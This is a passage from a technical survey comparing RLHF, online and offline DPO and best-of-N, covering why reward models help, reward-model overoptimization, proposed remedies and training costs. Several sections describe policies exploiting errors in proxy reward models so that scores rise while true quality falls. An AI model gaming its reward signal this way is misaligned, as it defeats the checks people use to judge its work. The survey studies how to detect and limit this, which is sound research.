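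For online DPO, the starting policy generated 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. All sampling happened once, before training, so this was one round of iterative DPO rather than online training in the strict sense. The table gives win rates from the later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against human-written ones.

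| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the fine-tuned model took as many update steps as one pass of offline DPO, and its win rate was about six points higher at both model sizes. Online DPO from the offline DPO model also beat two passes of offline DPO, which took the same total number of steps. With 600 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the six-point gap is unlikely to be chance. An online round also improved on offline DPO when Swamy and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's judgments with a measure of how well the policies fitted the preference data, with a penalty for drift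 from the reference model.

However, each online pair contained the summaries that the reward model ranked best and worst out of 25, whereas each offline pair contained two existing summaries. This selection may have given online DPO higher-quality chosen responses, and earlier experiments showed that their quality matters a great deal.

### Explanations that didn't fit

Extra samples might make optimization easier even though they add no information. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku with more squares filled in than it needs for a unique solution. They tested the idea by adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the data for online DPO. The win rate rose only slightly, from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

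They also built a narrower dataset to test whether reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The fine-tuned model wrote every summary, and GPT-4o chose the winners. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, and a further online round raised this to 65.2%. Online training therefore still had an advantage, although this test had no second offline pass for comparison.

The narrower dataset also gives some evidence that the source of the responses matters. Starting from the fine-tuned model, online DPO reached 58.8%, two points above offline DPO, compared with a six-point gap in the main experiment. The gap may have shrunk because the offline pairs now came from the model itself. Swamy and colleagues expected the two methods to score similarly, since the online run mostly relabeled the same model's samples.

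Their next experiment compared two kinds of reward model. A whole-response reward model gives the finished text one score. A token-wise reward model adds up a policy's log-probabilities for the individual tokens, and DPO's implicit reward does the same but subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities. On held-out pairs, the 1.4-billion-parameter models achieved a likelihood of 0.593 with whole-response scoring, 0.567 with token-wise scoring and 0.526 with the implicit reward, where guessing would give 0.5. The ranking was the same for the 2.8-billion-parameter models.

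These likelihoods depend on the size of the score differences as well as on which response wins. The three kinds of model scaled their scores differently, and the whole-response models also used a learning rate ten times higher. Best-of-N is a fairer test because it uses only the ranking. With large enough N, whole-response models picked the best summaries, followed by token-wise models and then the implicit reward. So the same human choices produced a better verifier when the model scored whole responses.

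### Why judging may be easier to learn than generating

For many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. Swamy and colleagues use the example of a maze. Judging a route only requires checking whether it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to go at every point.

Generating text has a similar difficulty. When choosing a token, a policy has to account for how good the possible continuations are. That depends on what the reference model tends to generate as well as on the reward, as it does for the prefix scores used in search. A whole-response reward model only has to score the finished text, so its task can be simpler even if it is as large as the policy.

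The explanation also assumes that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. Researchers have often observed this tendency, though they disagree about its cause. If it holds here, the first stage of RLHF finds a relatively simple judge, and the second finds a policy optimal for that judge. RLHF therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for simple judges, while DPO searches among all policies. The smaller search needs less data, so RLHF can make better use of the same preference data.

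Swamy and colleagues proved that an offline method restricted to the same policies as RLHF would reach the same solution, provided the policy network can represent the optimal policy for every simple judge. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction other than fitting a reward model first.

Shi and colleagues proved that a reward model can need far less data than DPO. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. DPO must also learn how the first token affects the second, which makes all d features relevant. Ignoring constants, the error after n pairs is k · log(d)/n for the reward model and at least d/n for DPO. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the reward model needs about a fourteenth as many pairs.

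This proof is limited because the reward model achieves that rate only with a method that restricts how many features it uses, and that method takes a lot of computation. The guarantee for the more efficient alternative is no better than DPO's at the sample sizes where the lower bound for DPO applies. Shi and colleagues' experiments are more directly relevant because they use ordinary training. With 1,000 to 9,000 safety preferences, reward models learned more from small datasets than DPO did.

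### Testing the explanation

If summaries are easier to judge than to write, a small reward model should be enough for a large policy. Swamy and colleagues found that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model selected summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. Using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy gave no clear advantage either, but making the policy larger improved the summaries.

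If this explanation is right, online training should also lose its advantage when generating a response is no harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the first test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and an online round raised this only to 23.2%. The result fits the prediction, but other explanations fit it too. For example, there are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset can cover them more easily.

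The second test used ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. A perfect judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, an online round 0.352, and a second offline pass 0.358. But a reward model that can't see the reference will struggle to predict ROUGE-L, so online training might not help here even if the explanation were wrong. In addition, the offline pairs were already the best and worst of 25 samples from the fine-tuned model, ranked by ROUGE-L.

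The explanation predicts that the gap should vanish with practically unlimited preference data, because offline training could then learn the optimal policy directly. In the first version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They argue that the dataset was still too small to show the predicted decline, which would make the prediction hard to test at a realistic scale. The gap in this test was also larger than in the main experiment, and the later version of the paper leaves the test out.

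The NVIDIA experiments are harder to explain this way, because online training with a reward model fitted to the existing pairs performed worse than offline DPO. Even if a reward model is easier to learn than a policy, it may not be good enough to train one.

Swamy and colleagues also predict larger gaps on tasks that need more planning, such as long conversations and agent work. If judging responses were much easier than generating them on such tasks, but online training didn't help even with an accurate reward model, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

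### Can a model judge answers it can't generate?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that token-wise reward models don't have to learn to generate good answers in order to judge them. This contradicts one version of the argument, which holds that these models judge poorly because they have to learn both. A policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while making correct answers at most exp(δ/β) times as likely as before. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 148. If correct answers start with a total probability of one in a billion, the policy can identify them reliably and still almost never write one.

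Razin and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such cycles are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the whole-response model's 98.0%, but the policy behind it generated no correct cycles.

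One explanation for the weakness of token-wise models is that they are sensitive to exact wording. Training raises the probability of the tokens in a chosen response, which can lower the probability of other tokens that would express the same thing. A whole-response model scores an internal representation of the text, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. In one experiment, both kinds of model learned to prefer agreement to disagreement with perfect accuracy. On paraphrases of the same answers, the whole-response models were still always right, but the token-wise models were right only about 2% of the time.

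The difference was smaller, and didn't always favor whole-response scoring, when they trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback.

| Test responses | Whole-response accuracy | Implicit-reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

These results support Swamy and colleagues' finding that whole-response models judge familiar kinds of text better, but Razin and colleagues explain it differently. They also show that the advantage can reverse on a new type of task. They accept that the generation-verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, since their experiments compare how well models rank responses rather than how well they write them.

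### The explanation from coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024), by Yuda Song and colleagues, offers a rival explanation, though it shares three authors with *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. As Swamy and colleagues summarize it, offline training can't properly control the policy's distance from the reference model. That distance is measured by KL divergence, which is an average over the policy's own responses. Offline DPO never samples those responses, so it can control the divergence only if the dataset covers every response the policy might write. Online training can measure the divergence on the policy's own samples, so weaker coverage is enough.

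Online training could help without new preference data because the reference model can assign a probability to any new response, even an unlabeled one. Song and colleagues therefore proposed adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on freshly sampled responses.

Swamy and colleagues accept that poor regularization contributes to the gap but give four reasons why it can't fully explain it. Adding the KL penalty to DPO doesn't completely close the gap. SimPO performs well without a reference model. Online methods also outperform offline ones on some tasks where staying close to the reference hardly matters. Their own online and offline runs used the same regularizer and still differed.

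The first and third points are the most persuasive. SimPO's benchmark scores show that a model can do well without explicit regularization, but not that drift is generally harmless. The last point is weaker than it looks, because the same DPO loss can have different effects on different data. It acts on responses the policy is likely to write when the pairs come from the policy's own samples, but may leave many of those responses unconstrained when the pairs are stored, as Song and colleagues' argument implies.

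Newer theory has added to the coverage explanation without settling the dispute. Kim and colleagues proved that online DPO can improve its own coverage, but in their analysis the true preferences determine the labels for each new batch. Every round therefore adds preference data, so the proof does not explain why online training would help without it.

Shi and colleagues' result for two equally limited models comes closer to an answer. Their online DPO also uses true labels, but the offline methods already have unlimited data, so the new labels add no information. Online DPO can still do better because a limited model can't fit every comparison. Sampling from the current policy gives more weight to comparisons between its likely responses, so the model makes fewer of its errors on those comparisons. This could also help explain why shuffling the data removed most of the online advantage in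 DeepMind's experiment, since shuffled responses no longer match what the policy is currently likely to write.

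## How hard can each method push an imperfect verifier before quality falls?

A reward model fitted to existing preferences is useful only while its scores track true quality. In the NVIDIA experiments, the scores kept rising while the responses got worse. This is called overoptimization, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. RLHF, DPO and best-of-N can all overoptimize, but they start to do so at different distances from the starting model.

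### Gold and proxy rewards

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires rating a policy at many stages of optimization, which is expensive with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the gold score.

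The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gain:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. The RL formula can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

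Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-N, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For RL, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd.

Take the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for RL.

| KL divergence | N needed for best-of-N | Gain, best-of-N | Gain, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
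| 6.25 nats | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 nats | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 54.6 nats | about 10²⁴ | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 nats | more still | out of reach | 1.39 |

In this example, pushing best-of-N far past its peak would take an impractical number of samples, whereas more training steps can always push an RL run further.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy started out better, so it gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

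### Why equal divergence is not equal optimization

In the experiments, RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. The divergence of best-of-N grows only with log N, but each RL update starts from the previous policy, so changes accumulate, including ones unrelated to the reward. For example, if a model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", a policy that always writes "Certainly" has moved 0.69 nats without any gain in quality.

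Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, RL and best-of-N looked much more alike, though RL reached a higher peak. The warning also applies to DeepMind's comparison of online and offline training at equal divergence. The peak win rates from that comparison are safer evidence because they don't depend on how much each method improved per unit of divergence.

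### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the model keeps giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then the gold score still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score.

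*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that how hard best-of-N can push an imperfect verifier depends on the verifier's largest errors. At N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, so the verifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to their quality. If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score still indicates a good response, and more samples keep improving quality. If errors are heavy-tailed, very large ones are much more common. An extreme score then usually reflects a large error, and as N grows, quality eventually falls back to that of a random response. It can fall even lower if the verifier makes its largest errors on bad responses.

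Such failures were rare in their tests on real models. Among 65 combinations of task and reward model, with N = 32 responses per prompt, quality fell only in code generation. That is a small N, but they found no statistically clear decline with 256 answers per math problem when reward models saw both question and answer. When one reward model saw only the answers, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256.

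Accuracy can fall much further with a weaker reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used an older open reward model to choose among N answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on grade-school math peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

### DPO without a reward model to exploit

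The quality of a DPO-trained policy rises and falls in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β for each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss is zero once the chosen response leads by a set margin. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

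For all three losses, win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a small β did best after a quarter of one pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, which fits its finite target for the gap.

Gao's RL formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But Gao's best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of KL divergence), fitted them about as well as the RL formula. The results therefore show that win rates rise and then fall, but not which formula describes the curve.

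The likely cause is that DPO's loss doesn't directly constrain the probability of responses outside the dataset, as in the three-response counterexample. Contradictory labels make this worse. If one annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ and another prefers y₂ to y₁, the loss is lowest when the two have equal implicit rewards, however small their combined probability. The policy can then move nearly all its probability to a y₃ that nobody judged. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on one preference between two short sequences, and with all three losses it gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

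In RLHF, the policy exploits errors in a separate scorer. In DPO, the policy is its own scorer, so there is no rising proxy score to watch during training. As in DeepMind's experiments, the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate poorly for DPO and SLiC, and so did the loss.

### How much optimization a preference dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data delayed the decline, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

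√min(log M, K)

Their model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The proof limits the gain in two ways:

1. A budget of K nats allows about as much selection as picking the best of e^K random responses. The best of n normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so the gain is at most σ√(2K).
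2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the others. Even perfect use of the data can therefore do no better than picking the best of those 2pM, which limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Suppose p is 0.001. With 30,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 2.87σ, and a budget of 4.1 nats is enough to reach that limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is only 25% higher, at 3.58σ, and reaching it takes 6.4 nats.

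The rule is to set K near log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The divergence of best-of-N grows with log N, so N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The rule is more useful for deciding how K should change than for choosing its value, because p is unknown for a real dataset. The proof also leaves a gap of up to a factor of two in K for large datasets, because the procedure that Aouad and colleagues constructed to achieve the predicted growth has √(2M) where the upper limit has 2M.

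In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled responses to real chatbot prompts. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward on 128 new prompts. The table shows how much of the variation in these peaks each of four formulas explained for the smallest proxy.

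| Peak gain grows with | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The √log M formula explained 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the largest. With noisy labels, which the team tested on the two smaller proxies, it explained about 95% or 96%. Results were similar when the team reweighted the samples to imitate the optimum of RLHF instead of using best-of-N.

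The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is strong, but the evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. Statistical tests favored √log M for the two larger proxies with clean labels, but the two formulas were practically tied for the smallest. The experiment added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so it doesn't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more prompts. It also didn't test the rule for K directly or train a policy with RL.

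### Is best-of-N optimal?

Separate theoretical work examines whether best-of-N makes good use of a given reward model. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) note in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that these studies assume the model's accuracy instead of deriving it from preference data.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured success by the average true reward. They assumed a small mean squared error ε² on the reference model's responses. C measures how poorly the reference model covers a good target policy, with 1 meaning perfect coverage. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the target by at most

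C/N + ε√N

As N grows, the first term falls because more samples make a good response more likely, and the second rises because they also make an overrated response more likely. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms add up to 0.2 at N = 100 and to about 1 at N = 10,000. The theoretical limit for any method is ε√C, or about 0.03 here. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no choice of N brings best-of-N down to that limit.

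Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. A response's probability then grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of exponentially. Adding a bad response D to the earlier example with A, B and C shows the difference. D has a reference probability of 0.001, but the verifier mistakenly gives it a reward of 10.

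| Method | Chance of returning D |
|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% |
| Optimum with a KL penalty, β = 1 | 89% |
| Optimum with a χ² penalty, β = 1 | 1.0% |

InferenceTimePessimism uses rejection sampling to draw from the χ² optimum, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. With a suitable β, it reaches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, March 2026) is more favorable to best-of-N. It measures success by win rate, and the verifier's error by how often the verifier misjudges a random pair of the reference model's responses. Under these assumptions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The paper also constructs cases where the χ² method does much worse than the best alternative.

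The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends on whether the size of a reward difference matters. Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on rare responses with large reward differences, which can change the average reward a lot but hardly affect the win rate. In a win rate, a leaked medical record counts as one lost comparison, the same as a clumsy sentence. Win rate is a reasonable measure for everyday chat, but average reward is better when rare failures do serious harm. If every response is either right or wrong, the two measures agree and tuned best-of-N is close to optimal under both.

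The practical difference may be small. Huang and colleagues report several cases where their method reached a higher reward, but Sriraman and Block read the same experiments as mostly favoring tuned best-of-N, which did better or needed fewer samples.

According to both papers, too large an N does harm. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top 1/M by score, with M now a fixed setting. With N = 1,000 and M = 16, the method picks from the top 63 responses, so it would return D about 1.6% of the time, about as often as best-of-16 would. Raising N further can't increase the pressure on the verifier, but it brings little benefit.

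### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Methods | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | RLHF, DPO | An independent check of quality during training | Gives up any later gains |
| Stronger KL penalty | RLHF, DPO through β | The reference model | Also blocks useful changes |
| Smaller N | Best-of-N | Some trusted labels to choose N | Misses rare good responses |
| Ensemble | RLHF, search | Several reward models | Errors that all the models share |
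| Pessimism about unusual responses | Mainly search | A measure of how unusual a response is | Penalizes unusual good responses |

A KL penalty may do little more than early stopping does. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, and the penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner. They warn that this result could depend on the training settings.

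Using an ensemble of reward models can improve the quality of the final responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Suppose they score one response 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and another 1.0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.5 and 6.0. The second has the higher average, 2.2 against 2.0, only because one model gave it 6.0. Taking the lowest of the five scores favors the first response, and so does subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

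With either of these rules, best-of-N showed no overoptimization up to N = 12,500, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Simple averaging did not prevent it with the noisy labels. PPO also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to avoid overoptimization. With a single reward model, it needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance. The proxies in these main tests had only 44 million parameters. Five models trained on the same data may also share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, that would not show up as disagreement between them.

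Yu and colleagues consider the χ² method too conservative because it restrains all departures from the reference model alike. Their method, "caution", trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. Large prediction errors indicate unusual responses, and the method subtracts a penalty from their scores. With this penalty, accuracy on grade-school math peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, a smaller drop than without the penalty. However, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response gave 22.1% at N = 512, so using the reward model reduced accuracy on that test.

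Choosing a smaller N is the remedy that takes the fewest resources, and a modest set of trusted labels can help find the right value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HedgeTune, which calculates the best N from a single calibration against true rewards. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which Aminian and colleagues found most helpful when the reward model is poor. Gui and colleagues use half of their labeled data to check whether the top-scoring responses are worse than average and, if so, to set a cap on N. They use the other half to confirm that the cap helps.

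Unlike these remedies, collecting new comparisons from the current policy adds information about what people prefer. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate the benefit. If a run covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gain rises by βd log k. With the constants used above, two stages would raise the gain at d = 7.39 from 1.48 to 2.50. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the stage distances add up to d. They expect it to fail once the stages become too short.

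## What does each method cost to train and to run?

Each further round of comparisons and retraining takes labelers' time, computer memory and time on GPUs, the processors that run the models. Counting arithmetic operations gives a rough comparison of the methods, and published training reports show where that count is wrong.

### Counting operations

A model with P parameters needs about 2P operations to read or generate a token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6P operations, because computing the gradients takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. The estimates here assume that every response has L tokens, and they leave out the prompt.

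In offline DPO, training the policy on a pair of responses takes 12PL of compute and running the reference model on them takes 4PL, for a total of 16PL. In GRPO with a KL penalty and a reward model as large as the policy, each response takes 2PL to generate, 2PL to score, 2PL to run through the reference model and 6PL to train on. That makes 12PL per response, or 96PL for a prompt with eight responses. PPO's value network, if it is as large as the policy, can add as much as 8PL per response. Online DPO takes 48PL per prompt if it samples and scores eight responses but trains only on the best and the worst.

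A best-of-N answer takes 4NPL operations, half to generate the candidates and half to score them. A plain answer takes 2PL, so best-of-16 takes 32 times as many.

Running GRPO on 100,000 prompts takes 9.6 million PL of compute, and best-of-16 adds 62PL to every answer. The extra compute for search therefore equals the compute for training after about 155,000 answers, which a service that answers 10,000 questions a day reaches in 16 days. P and L cancel, so the break-even point is the same for small and large models, provided that training responses and users' answers are equally long.

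| Change to the example | Training cost, million PL | Extra cost per answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 62PL | 155,000 answers |
| Best-of-4 | 9.6 | 14PL | 686,000 |
| Best-of-64 | 9.6 | 254PL | 38,000 |
| Reward model a tenth of the policy's size | 8.2 | 33PL | 246,000 |
| Reward model ten times the policy's size | 24 | 350PL | 69,000 |
| Three passes over the prompts | 28.8 | 62PL | 465,000 |
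| Offline DPO on 100,000 stored pairs | 1.6 | 62PL | 26,000 |

Scoring with a large reward model accounts for half of the operations in best-of-N search but only a sixth of those in GRPO training. Many verifiers are small, however. Quamar and colleagues paired policies of about 7 or 8 billion parameters with scorers of 0.07 to 7 billion. A scorer with 0.3 billion parameters adds about 4% to the compute needed to generate responses with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

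The break-even point compares costs and assumes nothing about whether the two kinds of answer are equally good.

### Why generation takes longer than the count suggests

A GPU can process all the tokens of a stored response in parallel, but it has to generate a new response one token at a time, fetching the model's weights from memory for each token. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, and Nvidia's H100 GPU can fetch roughly 3,000 gigabytes per second, so it can generate a single response at no more than about 200 tokens per second. The same GPU could process a stored text at about 25,000 tokens per second. Generating many responses together narrows the gap, because the GPU then uses each fetch for all of them.

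*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that pretraining used just over 40% of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed. Generating responses for reinforcement learning used about 1% in a test with responses of up to 32,000 tokens.

With 8 billion parameters and 500-token responses, GRPO on 100,000 prompts takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 40% of an H100's peak, that is 27 GPU-hours, or $53 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. If generation runs at 1% of peak instead, the total rises to about 200 GPU-hours, of which generation takes 178. Generating responses this short is probably more efficient than generating Olmo 3's, so the true figure should lie between these two totals.

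Slow generation also favors training over search, because generation makes up a sixth of GRPO's operations but about half of best-of-16's. With generation at 1% and everything else at 40%, the break-even point falls from 155,000 answers to about 58,000.

The balance between generation and update compute varies even among models of similar size. For one training method, *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) reports 1.6 GPU-hours for generation and 2.1 for the update with Qwen3-8B, but 9.9 and 4.1 with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct.

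The count also holds only if every prompt is useful. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses with identical rewards, and Ettinger and colleagues note that DAPO generates responses for three times as many prompts as it needs to fill a batch. If generation and scoring triple while the rest stays the same, a usable prompt requires 160PL instead of 96PL. Olmo 3's system avoids a fixed surplus by requesting responses only until the batch is full.

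### Keeping the hardware busy

In a synchronous training loop, the trainer waits for the last response in a batch, and the generators then wait for the trainer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that these delays are worst for reasoning models, whose answers can run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens, since one long answer can hold up the whole batch. Asynchronous training lets the generators continue while the trainer updates the policy.

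A synchronous step takes the generation time plus the update time, while an overlapped step takes whichever is longer, so overlap alone can at most double the speed. In a typical Olmo 3 run, generation took 1,000 seconds per step and the update took 125, so overlapping them saved only 11% of the step time.

Larger savings came from using the generators more efficiently. With static batching, a GPU starts a fixed set of responses and leaves a slot empty whenever one finishes early. Olmo 3's responses averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of about 32,000, so static batching would have wasted up to 54% of the generators' capacity. Continuous batching immediately fills each empty slot with a new response. In-flight updates add to the savings by loading new weights while responses are in progress, so the beginning of a response may come from an older policy than the end.

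| Olmo's reinforcement learning system | Tokens per second | Share of peak arithmetic speed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 881 | 0.30% |
| + continuous batching | 975 | 0.33% |
| + better threading | 1,358 | 0.46% |
| + in-flight updates | 2,949 | 1.01% |

Together, the changes made generation 3.3 times faster on the same hardware. In a full run with the 7-billion-parameter model, one pass over the prompts went from 14 days on nine servers to seven days on five with continuous batching and in-flight updates. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) also describes the two techniques as critical for training on very long responses.

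Asynchronous training introduces staleness, the number of updates by which a response lags behind the policy being trained on it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that PPO's clipping tolerates a small lag, but a large one can pull training toward an outdated policy. ROLL Flash, the subject of *Part II* (2025), sets a maximum lag. *Laminar* (2025) sets no maximum, but its responses are typically fewer than three versions old. The system in *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids staleness by overlapping generation and training only within a round. Training starts as soon as the first response arrives, but the next round waits for the new weights.

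The learning rate limits how stale a run's samples can be. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error from stale samples that grows with staleness times learning rate. Under this bound, raising the lag from two updates to eight would require a learning rate a quarter as large, which could cancel much of the gain in speed. The analysis covers GRPO without any correction for stale samples, such as filtering. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), a system called PACE filters finished responses before training. It reached its best score on math problems in 2 hours 54 minutes, sooner than either synchronous or ordinary asynchronous training.

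Semi-online DPO simplifies generation because the generators keep the same weights between refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation in most runs. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, which produces much longer responses, needed 64 GPUs for training and 160 for generation.

### Memory

In a common setup, each parameter being trained takes about 16 bytes of memory for the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages, while a frozen parameter takes 2. The following minimum memory requirements assume an 8-billion-parameter policy, with every other model the same size.

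| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reward model, reference model | 288 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 160 GB |
| GRPO with a rule and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| Best-of-N | None | Policy, reward model | 32 GB |

Online methods usually keep another copy of the policy for generation, which adds 16 GB. All of them also need working memory that grows with the length and number of responses. An H100 has 80 GB, so even offline DPO needs several GPUs for a model this size unless it uses a memory-saving technique, while best-of-N fits on one.

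*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists one saving for DPO: because the responses never change, the reference model's log-probabilities can be computed in advance and the model dropped during training. Reinforcement learning can also do without the reference model if the KL penalty is removed, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. They used rules to verify responses to math, code and precise instruction prompts, but used a 32-billion-parameter judging model for chat prompts. Switching from PPO to GRPO can also make it unnecessary to train a reward model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 no longer needed one after the switch. This is probably because PPO's value network often starts as a copy of the reward model.

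### GPU-hours in open projects

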